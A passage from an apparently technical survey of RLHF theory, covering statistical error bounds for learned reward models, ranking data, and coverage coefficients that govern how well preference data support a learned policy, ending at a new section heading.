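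So a wrong candidate can fit the labels slightly better than the true reward does. With a thousand candidates and δ = 0.05, its log-likelihood can be higher by at most 9.9, however large $n$ is. Zhan and colleagues therefore keep every reward whose log-likelihood is within a similar margin of the maximum, and this confidence set contains the true reward with high probability. The margin also indicates how precisely a developer needs to optimize. With 10,000 comparisons, a total difference of 9.9 is about 0.001 in the average training loss.

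The proof also has to show that candidates with wrong preference probabilities fall behind. Zhan and colleagues take this step from earlier work, but for a finite class it is short. Replace each ratio by its square root, which has expectation $\sum_o \sqrt{P_r(o)P_{r^\star}(o)}$. This equals $1 - h^2$, where $h^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two label distributions and is zero only if they agree. Write $h^2(r)$ for its average over the pairs that the data distribution generates. The product of $n$ square roots then has expectation at most $e^{-n h^2(r)}$, and the same use of Markov's inequality gives

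$$h^2(r) \le \frac{1}{n}\Big[\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta} + \frac{1}{2}\big(\ell_n(r^\star) - \ell_n(r)\big)\Big].$$

For the maximum-likelihood estimate, the last term is zero or negative. The squared difference between two preference probabilities is at most $2h^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_{\hat r}(a \succ b \mid x) - P_{r^\star}(a \succ b \mid x)\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{2\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

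With a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error is at most 4.5 percentage points. Every other reward in the confidence set satisfies the same bound with a somewhat larger constant.

The average log-likelihood of each candidate has random error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. An argument that used only this fact would bound the *squared* probability error at order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is a much slower rate. The likelihood ratio gives a faster rate because two candidates with similar predictions have similar log-likelihoods on any dataset, so most of the random error cancels when the proof compares them.

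### From probabilities to reward differences

A policy needs rewards, not preference probabilities. Let $u$ be the fitted reward gap for some pair and $v$ the true one. By the mean value theorem, $\Phi(u) - \Phi(v)$ equals $u - v$ times the slope of Φ at some point between them. If both gaps lie within the reward range, that slope is at least $1/\kappa$, so $|u - v| \le \kappa\,|\Phi(u) - \Phi(v)|$. Squaring and averaging over pairs gives

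$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_{\hat r} - \Delta_{r^\star}\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{2\kappa^2 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \Delta_r = r(x,a) - r(x,b).$$

This step introduces κ² into the offline guarantee. It requires every candidate reward, not just the true one, to stay within the reward range. The 4.5 percentage points in the calculation above become a reward error of 0.42 if $R_{\max} = 2$. If $R_{\max} = 5$, the error is 6.7, which is more than the whole range.

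The expectation is over pairs from the data distribution, so it can be small even when errors on rare responses are large. In the three-response example from the first section, only about 2% of pairs compare A with B or C, so A's reward could be off by 3.0 relative to the other two with an average error of 0.42.

### How the link factor grows

For the sigmoid, κ is close to $e^{R_{\max}}$ when the reward range is large. The last column below shows how many labels the bound requires for the same accuracy, relative to the number required for a range of 1.

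| Reward range | Preference for the better response at that gap | κ | Labels required by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 870 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 19 million |

Suppose judges compare the same two responses $m$ times and prefer the better one $k$ times. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap is $\log\frac{k}{m-k}$, with a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the true preference probability. With 100 comparisons and a true gap of 1, the standard error is about 0.23, so the estimate usually falls between 0.5 and 1.5.

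With a true gap of 5, the formula gives about 1.2, and even that is optimistic because the worse response never wins in 51% of samples, which makes the estimate infinite. The worse response wins once in 34% of samples, for an estimate of 4.6, and twice in 11%, for an estimate of 3.9. If the reward class has a cap, the estimate in the samples where the worse response never wins is the cap, which the developer chose.

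But the number of comparisons needed actually grows like κ, not κ². Getting the same standard error for a gap of 5 as for a gap of 1 takes about 30 times as many comparisons, not 870. Lopsided comparisons make the reward gap harder to infer from the probability, but they also make the probability easier to estimate, because a label with a 99.3% chance of coming out one way is less noisy than one with a 73% chance. The mean value step doesn't account for this reduction in noise.

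For the sigmoid, converting the Hellinger distance into reward differences without going through preference probabilities avoids the loss. The squared reward error is then at most $\pi^2 \kappa \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/n$. At $R_{\max} = 5$, this lowers the error in the running calculation from 6.7 to 1.2. The bound still grows exponentially with the reward range, and avoiding that requires a different algorithm, not just a better proof.

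Both versions also use the smallest slope in the range, even if nearly all the compared pairs have small gaps. They are therefore most pessimistic for datasets in which a few responses are terrible and the rest are close in quality.

### Bracketing numbers for infinite classes

The proof so far divides δ among finitely many candidate rewards. For an infinite class, we instead group rewards that imply almost the same preference probabilities and count the groups.

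Zhan and colleagues define an ε-bracket as a lower function and an upper function that each assign a value to both labels for every pair of responses. For each pair, the sum of the gaps between the two functions over both labels is at most ε. For example, a bracket might contain all rewards that put the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ between 0.69 and 0.71. For that pair, the lower function has the values 0.69 and 0.29, the upper function has 0.71 and 0.31, and the gaps add up to 0.04. The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain every candidate.

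The upper function is at least as large as $P_r$ for every $r$ in its bracket, so an upper bound on its likelihood ratio also bounds theirs. Its values can add up to $1 + \varepsilon$, slightly more than a probability distribution allows. With $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the product of $n$ ratios has expectation at most $(1 + 1/n)^n < e$ instead of 1. This adds only 1 to the logarithm, and with similar adjustments elsewhere, $\log \mathcal{N}(1/n)$ replaces $\log|\mathcal{R}|$.

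For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, Zhan and colleagues prove that $\log \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ is at most of order $d \log(BL/\varepsilon)$, where $B$ and $L$ bound the lengths of the parameter and feature vectors. This is because a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions has on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ points, and every parameter vector is close to one of them. With 4,096 features, $BL = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ for a million comparisons, $d \log(BL/\varepsilon)$ is about 57,000, compared with a log class size of about 7 for a thousand rewards.

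The same grid argument works for a smooth neural network, with the number of trainable parameters in place of $d$. For a reward model with billions of parameters, the resulting bound is vacuous at any realistic dataset size. Such models often predict preferences well on new data, so the number of parameters is probably a poor measure of how hard they are to fit, but the proof does not provide a better one.

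### Linear rewards and missing directions

Zhu and colleagues prove a sharper result for the linear case, without the factor $\log n$. Let the reward be $\langle\theta, \phi(x,a)\rangle$, let $z_i = \phi(x_i,a_i^+) - \phi(x_i,a_i^-)$ be the feature difference in comparison $i$, and define the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top.$$

The error is measured in the norm $\|v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}$. If the feature differences span all $d$ directions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

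$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_\Sigma \le C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The squared norm is the average of $\langle\hat\theta - \theta^\star, z_i\rangle^2$ over the pairs in the dataset, which is the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences.

The proof uses the gradient of the average loss at the true parameter $\theta^\star$ and the curvature of the loss. The gradient is an average of $n$ independent random vectors with mean zero. Each direction contributes order $1/n$ to its squared size, which is where $d/n$ comes from. The curvature is at least $1/\kappa$ times $\Sigma$, so as the parameter moves away from $\theta^\star$, the curvature soon raises the loss by more than the random gradient can lower it. The minimum is therefore close to $\theta^\star$.

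The exponent in κ differs between the statement of Zhu and colleagues' lemma and its proof. The statement uses $LB$, the largest possible reward, but the proof derives $2LB$, the largest possible reward difference. For $LB = 2.5$, κ is 14 under the stated formula and 150 under the formula in the proof.

The bound does not limit the error in directions that are absent from the data. If some vector $u$ is orthogonal to every $z_i$, then adding any multiple of $u$ to $\hat\theta$ changes neither the likelihood nor the norm in the bound. Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy and length, and the two responses in every pair have the same length. A weight of −10 on length then fits the labels as well as a weight of +10, and the value that training returns depends on the starting point and the regularization. The greedy policy, which maximizes the fitted reward, can then fail by writing extremely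 long or extremely short answers.

Directions that are nearly absent from the data cause a milder form of the same problem. If the feature differences in one direction are typically a hundredth the size of those in another, the same bound on the norm allows a parameter error a hundred times as large in the first direction. For a policy that exploits that direction, this can be almost as bad as having no data on it.

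Zhu and colleagues also state a version that holds for any data. It replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$ for some $\lambda > 0$ and adds $\lambda B^2$ under the square root. This makes the formula valid, but in directions absent from the data it limits the error to a constant times $B$ at best, which already follows from the assumption that both parameter vectors have length at most $B$.

If each response has its own reward parameter, as in the three-response example, we can test whether the labels determine every reward difference by drawing a line between each pair of responses that the dataset compares. They do if the lines connect all the responses. Only a constant added to every reward then remains unknown, and it doesn't affect the policy. For example, comparisons of A with B and B with C are enough to estimate the gap between A and C, although the errors of the two estimates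 add up.

### Rankings of several responses

Labelling is often cheaper if a judge reads $K$ responses to one prompt and ranks them all. The standard model for such data is the Plackett-Luce model, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the ranking has probability

$$P(a_1 \succ \cdots \succ a_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r^\star(x,a_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r^\star(x,a_j)}}.$$

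For $K = 2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. For responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the correct ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

A developer can maximize this likelihood directly, or split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as the developers of InstructGPT did. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true parameter. The split estimate converges because the Plackett-Luce model implies the Bradley-Terry model for every pair. But splitting loses some information because it treats the pairs as independent, even though a ranking with A above B and B above C always has A above C.

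The full likelihood has the smaller variance as the number of rankings grows. Zhu and colleagues checked this in simulations with three features, randomly drawn parameters and 10 to 500 rankings. As predicted, the full likelihood had the smaller error with more rankings, and its advantage was greater at $K = 9$ than at $K = 4$.

Their formulas for the asymptotic variance also show how many independent pairwise comparisons give as much information as one ranking. The table lists this number for equally good responses.

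| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Value with the full likelihood | Value after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses only 4% of the information at $K = 3$ and about 12% at $K = 9$, so it is a reasonable choice. It also needs only the pairwise probabilities to be right, not the whole model of how a judge builds a ranking. The bigger danger is treating the pairs as independent. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise labels, which together carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, so a developer who treats all 36 as independent will get standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.8. In the bounds of Zhu and colleagues, $n$ is the number of rankings.

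Their finite-sample bounds instead favor splitting, because the error bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^2$. They attribute this factor to a loose analysis, and the simulations support that explanation.

### Bounds that use the fitted parameters

For rewards that are not linear in their parameters, Zhu and colleagues' parameter bound has a term that does not vanish as the data grows. Zhan and colleagues' bound does vanish, but it depends on the bracketing number, which is rarely known for a neural network. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that vanishes and does not depend on a class size.

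They replace the feature difference $z_i$ with the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the parameters. For a linear reward the two are the same. Because they evaluate these gradients at the fitted parameters, a developer can compute the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ from the data and the trained model. Let $\hat\alpha$ be its smallest eigenvalue, which measures how well the data cover the worst-covered direction. For large $n$ and with no regularization term, their bound behaves like

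$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\hat\Sigma} \lesssim \frac{\kappa\, b_1}{\sqrt{\hat\alpha}} \sqrt{\frac{8 d \log(2d/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $b_1$ is the largest possible length of the reward's gradient and $d$ is the number of parameters.

The bound can be only partly computed. It still requires realizability, limits on the first three derivatives of the reward, a small enough parameter space and an $n$ above an unspecified threshold. The number of parameters also largely replaces the class size.

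Chen and colleagues choose new data by looking for pairs that raise $\hat\alpha$ the most. They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is known, with a reward network of 84 parameters. After training on 100 comparisons, the network predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly sampled trajectories raised this to 77.4%, and adding 50 that their rule selected raised it to 96.4%. This large difference is evidence for the selection rule, but not for the numerical value of the bound.

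The requirement that $\hat\alpha$ be positive is hard to meet in larger models. Since $\hat\Sigma$ is an average of $n$ matrices of rank one, its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. Even with more data, it is zero if any parameter cancels from every reward difference, as the bias of the output layer does. Chen and colleagues leave that bias out of their network. The theorem gives no guarantee for a reward model with eight billion trainable parameters and a million comparisons. If the developer freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer with 4,096 weights, $\hat\alpha$ can be positive, but the reward is then linear and the bound of Zhu and colleagues already applies.

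## Measuring whether the data cover a good policy

The bound on the fitted reward's error covers only the average over pairs in the data. A new policy can give some responses much more often than they appear in the data, so the reward's average error on the policy's responses can be larger. A coverage coefficient limits how much larger it can be.

### The transfer inequality

Suppose that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, and let $g(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - r^\star(x,a)$ be the error of the fitted reward. The error in the score of a policy $\pi$, measured relative to the reference policy, is

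$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g(x,a) - g(x,b)\big].$$

The first response comes from $\pi$, but the bound on the fit only covers responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Weighting each response by the density ratio $w(x,a) = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)$ turns the expression into an average over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a,b \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(x,a)\,\big(g(x,a) - g(x,b)\big)\big].$$

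The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The error in the policy's score is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\cdot\; \varepsilon_{\mathrm{data}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{data}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a,b \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(g(x,a) - g(x,b))^2\big].$$

Maximum likelihood controls $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{data}}$, while the other factor depends only on the policy and the data distribution.

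In the running example (rewards 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and reference probabilities 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49), the policy that always answers A has a ratio of 100 on A and zero elsewhere. This gives $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, so the error can grow by a factor of 10. Subtracting 1 from $w$ leaves the weighted average unchanged, because $g(x,a) - g(x,b)$ averages to zero over the data. It also lowers the factor to $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1)/2}$, which is 7.0 for "always A". An average error of 0.42 on the data therefore allows an error of about 3.0 in the score of "always A". The earlier example of a fit that is wrong only about A reaches this limit, so the inequality can't be improved without assumptions about which errors the fit can make.

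*Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the optimal policy with the learned policy directly. Both responses in a pair then come from new policies, so their weights multiply. If neither policy gives any response more than 100 times as often as the reference policy, the error can grow by a factor of 100. Comparing each policy with the reference policy and adding the two errors gives a factor of 10 + 10 = 20.

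### Two density ratios

The simplest coefficient is the worst-case density ratio,

$$C^\pi_\infty = \max_{x,a} \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}.$$

It is infinite if the policy ever gives a response that the reference policy never gives. Huang and colleagues use the average ratio instead:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2].$$

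This is exactly the quantity under the root in the transfer inequality. It also equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(w-1)^2]$, as expanding the square shows. (Some authors leave out the factor ½, and then the coefficient is one plus the divergence.)

| Policy | Expected reward | Worst-case ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
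| Regularized optimum, β = 1 | 0.78 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| Regularized optimum, β = 0.2 | 1.75 | 75 | 56 |
| Always A | 2.00 | 100 | 100 |

The average ratio can be much smaller than the worst-case ratio when the data miss only a few prompts. If a policy has a ratio of 1,000 on one prompt in a thousand and matches the reference policy on the rest, its worst-case ratio is 1,000 and its average ratio is about 2.

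A small KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't guarantee a small value of either coefficient. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can be exponentially large even when the divergence is bounded. Suppose a policy gives some response 1% of the time, the reference policy gives it with probability $10^{-20}$, and all other responses have the same relative probabilities under both policies. The divergence is then 0.4, but the worst-case ratio is $10^{18}$ and the average ratio is about $10^{16}$. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, while the transfer inequality depends on the average of the ratio itself. Song and colleagues therefore introduce a separate condition, local coverage, which limits the worst-case ratio for all policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

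### Counting only the errors that the reward class can make

Density ratios allow for any error $g$, including one that affects a single response. But the fitted reward has to come from the class $\mathcal{R}$, and many classes cannot make such an error. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient that takes this into account. With $\Delta_r = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$ as before, it is

$$C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \mu}\big[\Delta_{r^\star} - \Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}\big[(\Delta_{r^\star} - \Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\},$$

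where $\mu$ is a baseline distribution of responses that the developer chooses. The denominator is the error on the data, and the numerator is how much the candidate reward underrates the policy relative to the baseline. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the two that any candidate reward can produce.

This coefficient is the $C$ in the offline bound from the first section. If the baseline is the distribution of the second response in each pair, $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ is at most the square root of the worst-case ratio, so it is on the scale of the reward error and its square is on the scale of the number of labels. In the running example with an unrestricted reward class, $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ is 7.0 for "always A" and its square is 49.5. If the policy and the baseline are the same, the coefficient is zero, because no error in the reward can change the comparison of a policy with itself.

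For a linear reward $\langle\theta, \phi(x,a)\rangle$, the error in a policy's score is the inner product of the parameter error with the vector $v = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi]$. Cauchy-Schwarz then gives

$$|\langle \hat\theta - \theta^\star, v\rangle| \le \|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_\Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data. The second factor is the parameter error that Zhu and colleagues bound. The first, $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, is the linear coverage coefficient. It is large when the policy differs from the baseline in a direction in which the compared responses rarely differ.

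Suppose the reward in the running example has a single feature, with values 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Then $v = 2 - 0.52 = 1.48$ and $\Sigma = 0.54$, so the coefficient for "always A" is 2.0 and its square is 4.1. The same bound requires about twelve times as many labels if the reward class is unrestricted. The data still contain only about 20 useful comparisons with A, but the roughly 490 comparisons of B with C also provide information about A, because all three rewards depend on the same weight.

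When responses share features, the data can even cover a response they never contain. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose feature vectors are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the dataset compares only the first two. The step from the second vector to the third equals the step from the first to the second, so the known reward gap determines the unknown one. They also ran a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In a second simulation, the rewards of 500 responses were unrelated and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, although it had no information about their rewards.

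A small coefficient of this kind is reliable only to the extent that realizability holds. If A's true reward were −2 and the reward class still forced the three rewards onto a line, the many comparisons of B with C would outweigh the few that involve A. The fit would then overrate A with high confidence, and the coefficient would still be 2.0.

When actions have uncertain effects, the data have to satisfy a second coverage condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) requires the data to cover both feature differences, which are needed to estimate the reward, and the features of single steps, which are needed to estimate the transitions. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the single-step condition because the rewards are observed, while text generation needs only the condition on feature differences because the effect of adding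 a token is known.

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relaxes the worst case further by averaging coverage over a Bayesian posterior, which weights each model of the environment by its plausibility given the data. The resulting coefficient never exceeds the one for the worst plausible model. However, the analysis assumes that rewards are observed, and the coefficient depends on the prior.

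### Covering one policy or all of them

Single-policy concentrability means the coefficient is finite for one comparator policy, usually a good one. All-policy concentrability means it is finite for every policy in the class. Greedy algorithms generally need the stronger, all-policy condition.

To see why, let $A(\pi)$ be a policy's true reward relative to the reference policy and $\hat A(\pi)$ its estimate. The greedy policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate, so $\hat A(\hat\pi) \ge \hat A(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})$ and

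$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[A(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - \hat A(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})\big] + \big[\hat A(\hat\pi) - A(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Coverage of the comparator limits the first bracket. The second is the amount by which the fit overrates the policy the algorithm selects. That policy is not known in advance, and the algorithm tends to select policies that the fit overrates, so the proof needs coverage of every policy the algorithm might select. Pessimistic algorithms avoid the second bracket by scoring each policy under the least favourable plausible reward.

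Suppose that the reference policy also gives a fourth response, D, with probability 0.0001, and that D is as bad as C. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has about an 82% chance of not containing D, in which case the fit can assign D any reward if the reward class is unrestricted. A greedy algorithm might then choose "always D", whose average ratio is 10,000. The ratio for "always B" is still 2, so a single-policy guarantee still ensures a result almost as good as "always B" from a modest number of labels. An all-policy guarantee ensures almost nothing until the data contain enough examples of D.

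*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) narrows the all-policy condition to responses that at least one candidate reward function ranks first, since a greedy algorithm can never choose the others. If D were gibberish and every candidate reward function ranked it below B, the narrower condition would exclude D. The difference between the two conditions therefore depends partly on which responses the reward class rules out as top choices.

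KL regularization also helps greedy algorithms. With a bounded reward, the policy that maximizes the regularized objective has a ratio of at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, so every policy a greedy algorithm could select has finite coverage. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves an offline guarantee for greedy policies under this objective. Its coefficient measures how well the data cover a pair of policies, since each record contains two responses. But finite coverage can still be very poor. At $R_{\max} = 2$ and β = 0.1, the limit on the ratio is about 490 million.

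*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of ordinary offline reinforcement learning, calls all-policy coverage a strong condition that is hard to satisfy. Single-policy coverage is easier to satisfy but harder to check when the comparator is the optimal policy. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the coefficient then depends on an unknown policy, so it cannot be computed from the data alone. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a known model as the comparator, but the guarantee is then only that the learned policy will match that model.

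### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

In tasks with several steps, a dataset can cover each step well but whole trajectories badly. The per-step coefficient is the largest ratio, over all states, actions and steps, of how often the comparator takes that action in that state at that step to how often the data contain it. The per-trajectory coefficient is the same ratio for complete sequences of states and actions. If the steps are independent and the comparator takes one action twice as often as it appears in the data at each of 10 steps, the per-step coefficient is 2 and the per-trajectory coefficient is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

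Small changes also compound over a long text. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each position, and the new policy chooses one of them 55% of the time. The average ratio is $0.55^2/0.5 + 0.45^2/0.5 = 1.01$ per token and $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$ for 1,000 tokens. The worst-case ratio, for the text that always takes the favoured token, is $1.1^{1000}$, or about $10^{41}$.

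For language models, the per-step coefficient is no smaller than the coefficient for whole responses. The state is the entire text so far, so the probability of reaching the final state and adding the last token is the probability of the whole response. The two coefficients differ when many paths lead to the same state, such as when a robot can reach one position by several routes.

Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough when judges compare whole trajectories. For any per-step coefficient $C > 1$ and any horizon of at least two steps, there are problems in which every algorithm has an expected suboptimality of at least order $\min\{C-1,\,1\}$, however many comparisons it receives.

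The proof works because the data may not reveal which actions earn the reward. For example, a robot performs two steps, each either fast or slowly, and its state doesn't record how it performed the first. Every trajectory in the data has one fast step and one slow step, with the fast step first in half of them. Under one possible reward function, each fast step earns 1 and each slow step earns 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. Every trajectory in the data earns 1 in both cases, so the judges are equally likely to prefer either trajectory in a pair, and the labels carry no information about which reward function is true.

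The per-step coefficient is only 2, because the data contain both speeds half the time at each step. Depending on the reward function, the best policy earns 2 by performing both steps fast or both steps slowly, but the data contain neither trajectory. Any policy's expected rewards under the two reward functions add up to 2, so under one of them it falls at least 1 short of the optimum. An ordinary reinforcement learner would observe the reward for each step and solve the problem immediately.

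The per-trajectory coefficient is infinite in this example. Zhan and colleagues also state a separate result in which the per-step coefficient is $C$ and the per-trajectory coefficient over $H$ steps is $C^H$. The per-trajectory coefficient is actually infinite in the instance their proof uses, but independent steps like those in the 10-step example do give $C^H$.

Their second lower bound shows that the dependence on trajectory coverage is nearly tight. If the per-trajectory coefficient is at most $C$, no algorithm can guarantee an expected suboptimality below the order of

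$$\min\left\{C-1,\; \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}}\right\}.$$

The hard problem has two trajectories, one of which makes up a fraction $1/C$ of the data. The algorithm has to determine whether that trajectory's reward is slightly above or slightly below the other's. Only about $2n/C$ of the $n$ pairs compare the two trajectories with each other, so the algorithm cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than $\sqrt{C/n}$. With $C = 100$ and 1,000 pairs, there are about 20 useful comparisons, and the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.45. With $C = 10$, there are about 180 useful comparisons, and the standard error is about 0.15.

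The upper bound of Zhan and colleagues contains the same $\sqrt{C/n}$ as the lower bound, since $C_{\mathcal{R}}^2$ is at most the per-trajectory coefficient. The bounds don't match in the link factor or the size of the reward class, and their constants are far apart. For $C = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the explicit constants in the lower bound guarantee only that the error is at least 0.016. The lower bound also applies to the worst problem with a given trajectory coefficient, so it doesn't rule out a smaller error with a restricted reward class, such as the linear one above.

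The first lower bound does not apply when judges compare single actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues analyse this case assuming that judges prefer the action that leads to more reward if the optimal policy takes over afterwards. The data then have to cover the states the optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there, and the second actions in the pairs have to cover all possible actions. Their guarantee needs only per-step coverage, but judges have the much harder task of foreseeing how an optimal policy would continue.

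### Coverability

All the coefficients so far measure an existing dataset. The online bound of Xie and colleagues instead uses coverability, the worst-case ratio under the best possible data distribution:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\, \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \sup_{\tau} \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

Here $d^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces trajectory $\tau$, and $\mu$ can be any distribution over trajectories. The reference policy does not appear in the definition.

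With one prompt and finitely many responses, coverability is the sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response. A distribution $\mu$ proportional to these maxima achieves this value. No distribution can do better, because if the ratio of every policy's probabilities to $\mu$ is at most $c$, then each maximum is at most $c\,\mu(a)$, and since the values of $\mu(a)$ add up to 1, the sum of the maxima is at most $c$.

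Suppose the class contains only the reference policy and "always A". The maxima are 1, 0.50 and 0.49, so coverability is 1.99. If the reference policy gave A once in a million responses instead of once in a hundred, the density ratio for "always A" would rise from 100 to a million, but coverability would stay below 2 because the best distribution contains A about half the time. Xie and colleagues point out that coverability is also at most 2 in the example where naive online DPO needs exponentially many rounds. The good response in that example is easy to cover, but the algorithm may never try it.

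Coverability is at most the number of policies in the class and at most the number of possible responses. It is also at most $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the limit on the implicit rewards, because the reference policy is one possible choice of $\mu$. These bounds are often too large to be useful for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{2349}$ texts of 500 tokens, and $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$ is about 490 million at $V_{\max} = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. A useful bound therefore has to come from overlap between the policies. If the class consists of a million policies that each always give a different response, coverability is a million. If all the policies spread their probability over similar responses, it can be close to 1.

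The learner doesn't have to know the best distribution. When its current policy often gives responses that are rare in the earlier data, those responses enter the data, and low coverability limits how often this can happen. In tasks other than text generation, ordinary online reinforcement learning can rely on the coverability of single steps, which may be much smaller than that of whole trajectories, but Xie and colleagues expect algorithms based on the DPO loss to need the trajectory version.

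### Better coverage from imperfect reward models

A developer can also improve coverage by generating responses with a policy trained on an existing reward model, even an inaccurate one. Suppose the model gives A, B and C rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0 instead of the true 2, 1 and 0. At β = 0.2, its optimal policy answers A 19% of the time. Responses from this policy cover the true regularized optimum with an average ratio of 2.9, compared with 56 for the reference policy. But if the reward model rated A no higher than C, its policy would answer A about once in 7,500 responses, and its coverage would be much worse than the reference policy's.

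Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, show how to choose among several reward models of unknown quality. They prove that a policy with nearly optimal regularized reward also covers the optimal regularized policy well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^\star_\beta}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(a \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\right] \;\le\; 1 + K\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta},$$

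where the expectation also averages over prompts, and $K$ grows like $e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}$. The result depends on the KL penalty. Without it, a policy that always gives the second-best response can be almost optimal and yet never give the best one.

For the reference policy in the running example, the right-hand side is 8.8 at β = 1, while the true value is 1.3. At β = 0.2, the right-hand side is about 1.5 billion, while the true value is 56. The inequality is a good reason to prefer policies with high regularized reward, but it is too loose to predict coverage when β is small.

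Their online algorithm collects some of its data with the policy that has the highest estimated regularized reward. The candidates are the policies from the existing reward models and one that it fits offline to the data collected so far. If one of the reward models is good, regret is low in the early rounds. After enough rounds, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ without a factor for coverability, although this can take very many rounds when β is small. In their experiments, which fine-tuned T5 models to summarize text, they chose between policies by win rate against the current policy, because win rates are much easier to estimate than regularized rewards.

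## Learning offline with a reward model and pessimism

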